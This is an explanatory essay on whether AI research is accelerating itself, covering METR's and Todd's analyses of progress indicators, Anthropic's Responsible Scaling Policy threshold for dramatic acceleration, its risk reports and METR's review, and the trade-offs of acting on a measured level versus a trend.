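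Algorithms, the field closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven long-running series, including the strength of the chess engine Stockfish, the speed of commercial optimisation software and the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. Stockfish's Elo rating has risen by about 50 points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. AI made five credited contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, which account for a fairly small share of the total progress. Speedrun records have come more regularly since September 2025, and METR says contributors may have used AI without saying so.

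This pattern is weak evidence against strong feedback. Finding software flaws faster doesn't make the next AI model better, but discovering training algorithms faster would, and there is no sign of that in the public record. METR calls this absence a puzzle, because researchers have reported good results from using AI to optimise algorithms.

But AI companies have good reason to keep training improvements secret, so the most relevant discoveries are the least likely to become public. Differences in spending could also explain the pattern, since people have spent a great deal on running AI to find vulnerabilities, and the number found might have risen less without that money.

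Academic research as a whole shows little sign of acceleration. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers from a large public archive in June. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

### Todd's review of several indicators

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared four indicators: benchmarks, revenue, researcher uplift and the price of computing power. He concluded that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting but that it was too early to tell.

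On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted its score to the public ECI, it was roughly on trend. A reader pointed out that both comparisons use the same Anthropic scores, but the second also includes models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview was therefore ahead of Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, which is what we would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

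Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke or catching up. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't repeat every time. AI could have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Or AI could have sped up Anthropic's researchers enough to triple the pace of progress.

He found the first two most plausible. He doubted the last because a researcher uplift of about 1.6, Greenblatt's estimate, would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and even the staff's own figure of 4 would not double it.

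Total AI revenue can accelerate without feedback, and without any company growing faster, as the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If OpenAI keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold a year when Anthropic has a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic has half. Anthropic's growing share explains only part of the acceleration, because Anthropic also grew unusually fast in early 2026.

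The price of computing power rose by 30% in the four months before Todd's review, after previously falling by about 30% a year. We would expect this if AI workers were becoming more valuable and chips stayed scarce. But a rush of customers for coding agents would also raise the price, so the increase is better evidence of demand for AI than of the speed of research.

Todd had one model above Anthropic's trend and wanted to see whether the next one or two would also be above it. METR could draw on newer models and internal records when it attributed about 80% of Anthropic's later acceleration to AI.

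### The minimum evidence for self-acceleration

The pace of progress is the speedup multiplier times the pace without AI. Between two dates,

pace ratio = (later multiplier ÷ earlier multiplier) × (later pace without AI ÷ earlier pace without AI)

The table shows four hypothetical companies whose software progress has doubled in pace.

| What happened | Earlier multiplier | Later multiplier | Change in pace without AI | Pace ratio |
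|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new training method, no AI help | 1 | 1 | × 2 | 2 |
| More staff and chips, constant AI help | 1.5 | 1.5 | × 2 | 2 |
| Growing AI help | 1.2 | 2.4 | × 1 | 2 |
| Growing AI help, harder problems | 1.2 | 3 | × 0.8 | 2 |

AI helps at the second company but contributes nothing to its acceleration. At the fourth company, AI help accounts for more than the whole acceleration, because progress would have slowed without it. An observer needs at least three records to tell such companies apart.

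The first is the pace of progress at two or more dates, measured in the same way. As with the speedup itself, distinguishing a single step from a continuing rise takes at least three dates. OpenAI's record suggests using both loss and benchmark scores, since an acceleration can appear in one but not the other.

The second is a record of the non-AI inputs over the same period. Progress is accelerating itself only if the pace would still rise with staff and computing power held fixed. In the growth equation, this means the pace has to rise faster than the growth in inputs alone would raise it. The example company's inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, which alone would raise the pace 1.73-fold (2.5^0.6, with λ at 0.6). If its pace rises by 50% in a year, progress is accelerating, but it would have slowed down without the new people and chips. Self-acceleration is a possible explanation only if the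 pace rises by more than 73%, and the threshold is higher if the company also adopted a better training method that year.

The third is a speedup multiplier that rises as AI becomes more capable. The multiplier can also rise for a while because more employees start using the same model, or because the company spends more on running it. A company could separate these causes by giving one team an older model and a comparable team a newer one, at the same time and with the same budget, and comparing how much research each team finishes.

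Anthropic's public record meets only the first requirement. Outsiders can't check the second because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. Staff polls and code counts are only rough evidence on the third. OpenAI has published its loss at 13 points in time, but not the computing power behind each model or how much AI sped up the research.

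## What a "twice as fast" threshold can and cannot detect

A company may have to decide whether to slow down long before it has all three records, so the four views also differ on whether that decision needs proof that progress is accelerating itself or only a high speed. Anthropic gives its answer in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains a threshold for automated AI research.

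Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts it as crossed if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", which means that

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest extended rate it saw before such help;
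- the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to hiring, computing power or general productivity;
- a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### Two ratios, a cause and a forecast

The comparison with the fastest past rate is a pace ratio. The comparison with the rate expected without AI is like the speedup multiplier, but it covers all AI progress, not just software. The threshold is met only if both reach 2.

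Suppose AI makes a company's progress three times as fast as it would otherwise be, but research has become so hard that the company only matches its old pace. The comparison without AI gives 3, but the pace ratio is 1, so the company hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic revised the wording in July to settle this case. It reasoned that if harder problems have cancelled out AI's help so far, they may well keep doing so. A company that doubles its pace by buying chips has a pace ratio of 2, but it doesn't cross the threshold either, because AI contributed nothing.

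Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. At a doubled rate, it would grow about 81-fold. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of progress at its old pace (27 = 3³). By Greenblatt's and Cotra's conversions, this requires a researcher uplift of 7 to 9, even before problems get harder.

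The word "expects" means that a forecast can meet the threshold. Anthropic can expect a full year of doubled progress as soon as it sees how much a new internal model helps its researchers, without waiting a year to observe it. The threshold can therefore give an earlier warning than any record of past progress, but two people with the same data can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

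The result also depends on the baseline, which the policy defines as the "fastest extended rate" over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline for Anthropic ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa mentions that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is. If an earlier run of three generations was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the pace ratio under the policy would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

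The requirement of even greater acceleration is the only one that concerns where the pace is heading. This requirement also makes the policy hard to apply if the pace doubled in late 2025 and has been steady since, which is one way to read METR's graph. Cotra summarises the test as a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Someone who gives full weight to the requirement of even greater acceleration could accept METR's figures and still disagree with her.

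### How the threshold changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for AI that can fully automate entry-level research work and another for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. After readers found parts of the new wording unclear, Anthropic (2026) published a clearer definition of the threshold in April, and the July revision followed. Anthropic explains in the change log that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

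The consequences of crossing the threshold changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the February rewrite replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued.

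Under the present policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic also redacts so much of a risk report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions, it must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version. The policy requires a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it.

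### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had already warned Anthropic about the kind of acceleration the threshold is meant to catch. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It considered Anthropic's staff survey too small and coarse to show much, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

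The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covers models in use on July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which Brinsa describes as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

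None of the methods described so far could distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from a ratio of 2. METR's benchmark estimate for the period up to October was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. The interval also doesn't cover all the uncertainty.

It's also unclear whether the factor in the public report is the one in the policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it as comparing the speed of Anthropic's research with and without AI. If "research" here means software progress, and software supplies two thirds of all progress, a factor of 1.97 would make overall progress only about 1.65 times as fast, putting Anthropic further from the threshold than the reported factor suggests.

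METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. That same week, Cotra noted that Anthropic had told investors, in the registration statement for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

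Anthropic had given other figures in between. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup at 1.5 or more in late September. A card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7. These figures can't be combined into a trend with the July estimate of just under 2, because they come from different models and methods.

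To meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, Anthropic has to observe or expect a doubling in speed, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. If a plausible doubling were enough, the July models would have crossed the threshold according to Anthropic's own private estimate. Anthropic would then have had to arrange an external review of the entire report if its redactions were also extensive enough. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, could have requested a review anyway but didn't. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its own assessment, and its review appeared 16 weeks after the date the report covers.

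### Companies above and below the line

Progress can start accelerating itself well below the "twice as fast" threshold, and crossing the threshold doesn't prove that it has. The table shows four versions of the example company over a year, calculated with the growth equation. All have an r of 1.2, and their staff and computing power keep growing as before. Software previously supplied two thirds of their progress, and AI accounts for the whole increase in pace.

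| Uplift elasticity | Overall pace today | Overall pace a year later | Would software progress keep accelerating with staff and chips fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.35 | No |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2 | Yes |

Only the company that hasn't doubled its pace is accelerating itself. Its product εr is 1.2, above the required 1, but its overall progress is only 13% faster than before. An analysis as imprecise as METR's probably couldn't distinguish that from no change. A year later its pace is 2, the same as the pace of the company with an elasticity of 0.5. If nothing in the model changes, after another year the accelerating company's pace is about 5, while the other company's is still 2.

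The requirement of even greater acceleration could in principle separate these companies, but Anthropic can apply it only by judging what the elasticity is.

The threshold can also miss models that are mainly good at research, because it refers to overall capabilities. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, a system that Anthropic uses only internally. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a released model, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it didn't need them for its purpose.

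If such a model speeds up research, the effect on overall capabilities may appear only when the next model is ready. The word "expects" would allow Anthropic to count the effect earlier, but only if it treats the researcher test as a reason to expect faster progress.

### The cost of waiting for a second measurement

A company that measures a speedup of 2 could measure again three months later to see whether it is growing. The table shows how much the speedup would rise in that time if computing power stayed constant. It uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, so a speedup of 2 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 3.5. The doubling times are those given earlier for uplift minus 1.

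| Doubling time of the excess | Speedup now | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 3.5 months | 2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 months | 2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 months | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

With the 3.5 months that the AI Futures Project derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the speedup reaches about 2.6 before the second measurement. With the 20 months implied by METR's survey respondents, the speedup hardly changes during the wait. The company doesn't know which row applies to it, and waiting does the most harm in the cases the second measurement is meant to detect.

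A company at double its old pace makes six months' worth of ordinary progress during a three-month wait, even if the speedup doesn't rise. If Anthropic was already near double its old pace in July, it made more than seven months' worth between the date its report covers and METR's review.

Waiting may also reveal little if the company measures the wrong thing. In the 3.5-month case, uplift rises 58%, from 3.5 to 5.6. But the problems get harder meanwhile, so with the example company's β and old pace, software progress rises only from 2 to about 2.2 times the old rate. A benchmark analysis with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 couldn't detect that change, but a good experiment on researcher uplift might detect the 58% rise in uplift.

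A company can avoid most of this problem by measuring early. If it measures uplift every quarter, starting when its speedup is 1.3 or 1.5, it will already have a trend when the speedup reaches 2. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and could include a comparable measurement in each one, though the policy doesn't require this.

### Acting on a level or on a trend

The case for acting on a level, without waiting for a trend, is that high speed causes problems even if it doesn't last. When progress runs at double the old pace, a company has half as much time to test each advance and improve its security before the next one. This also applies to the company whose pace will fall back to 1.35, for as long as its pace stays high. Brinsa adds that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its public disclosure. Outsiders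 who wait for a trend before acting lose part of that time.

One argument for requiring a trend is that a threshold based on a single level can produce false alarms. The industry's pace rose by a factor of about 1.85 in 2024, when AI could do little to help its developers, so a slightly larger jump would have met a rule based on the pace ratio alone. Anthropic's causal requirement is meant to exclude such cases, but it requires only that AI's help be a plausible cause, which is now true of almost any acceleration. An unnecessary delay after a false alarm can also harm safety. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

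False alarms could also weaken the rule. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic or any other leading company to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But he wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why a crossing shouldn't count. By this argument, a threshold that asks whether further acceleration "seems likely" is riskier than a numerical one, because it makes such reasons easier to find.

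The better rule depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. An external review or tighter security does little harm if the alarm is false, so a company has no good reason to wait for a trend before acting. It could even act at a speedup of 1.5. Anthropic's policy allows for this by suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger milder versions of the same safeguards.

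A halt in training costs much more, so evidence of a trend is more valuable, but the company still doesn't need proof. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that its speedup is rising fast, and is choosing between a three-month halt now and a three-month wait for more data. Halting now is better if waiting when the speedup is rising fast would do more than four times as much harm as halting when it isn't. The company can keep measuring uplift on its existing models during the halt and use the results to decide whether to resume.
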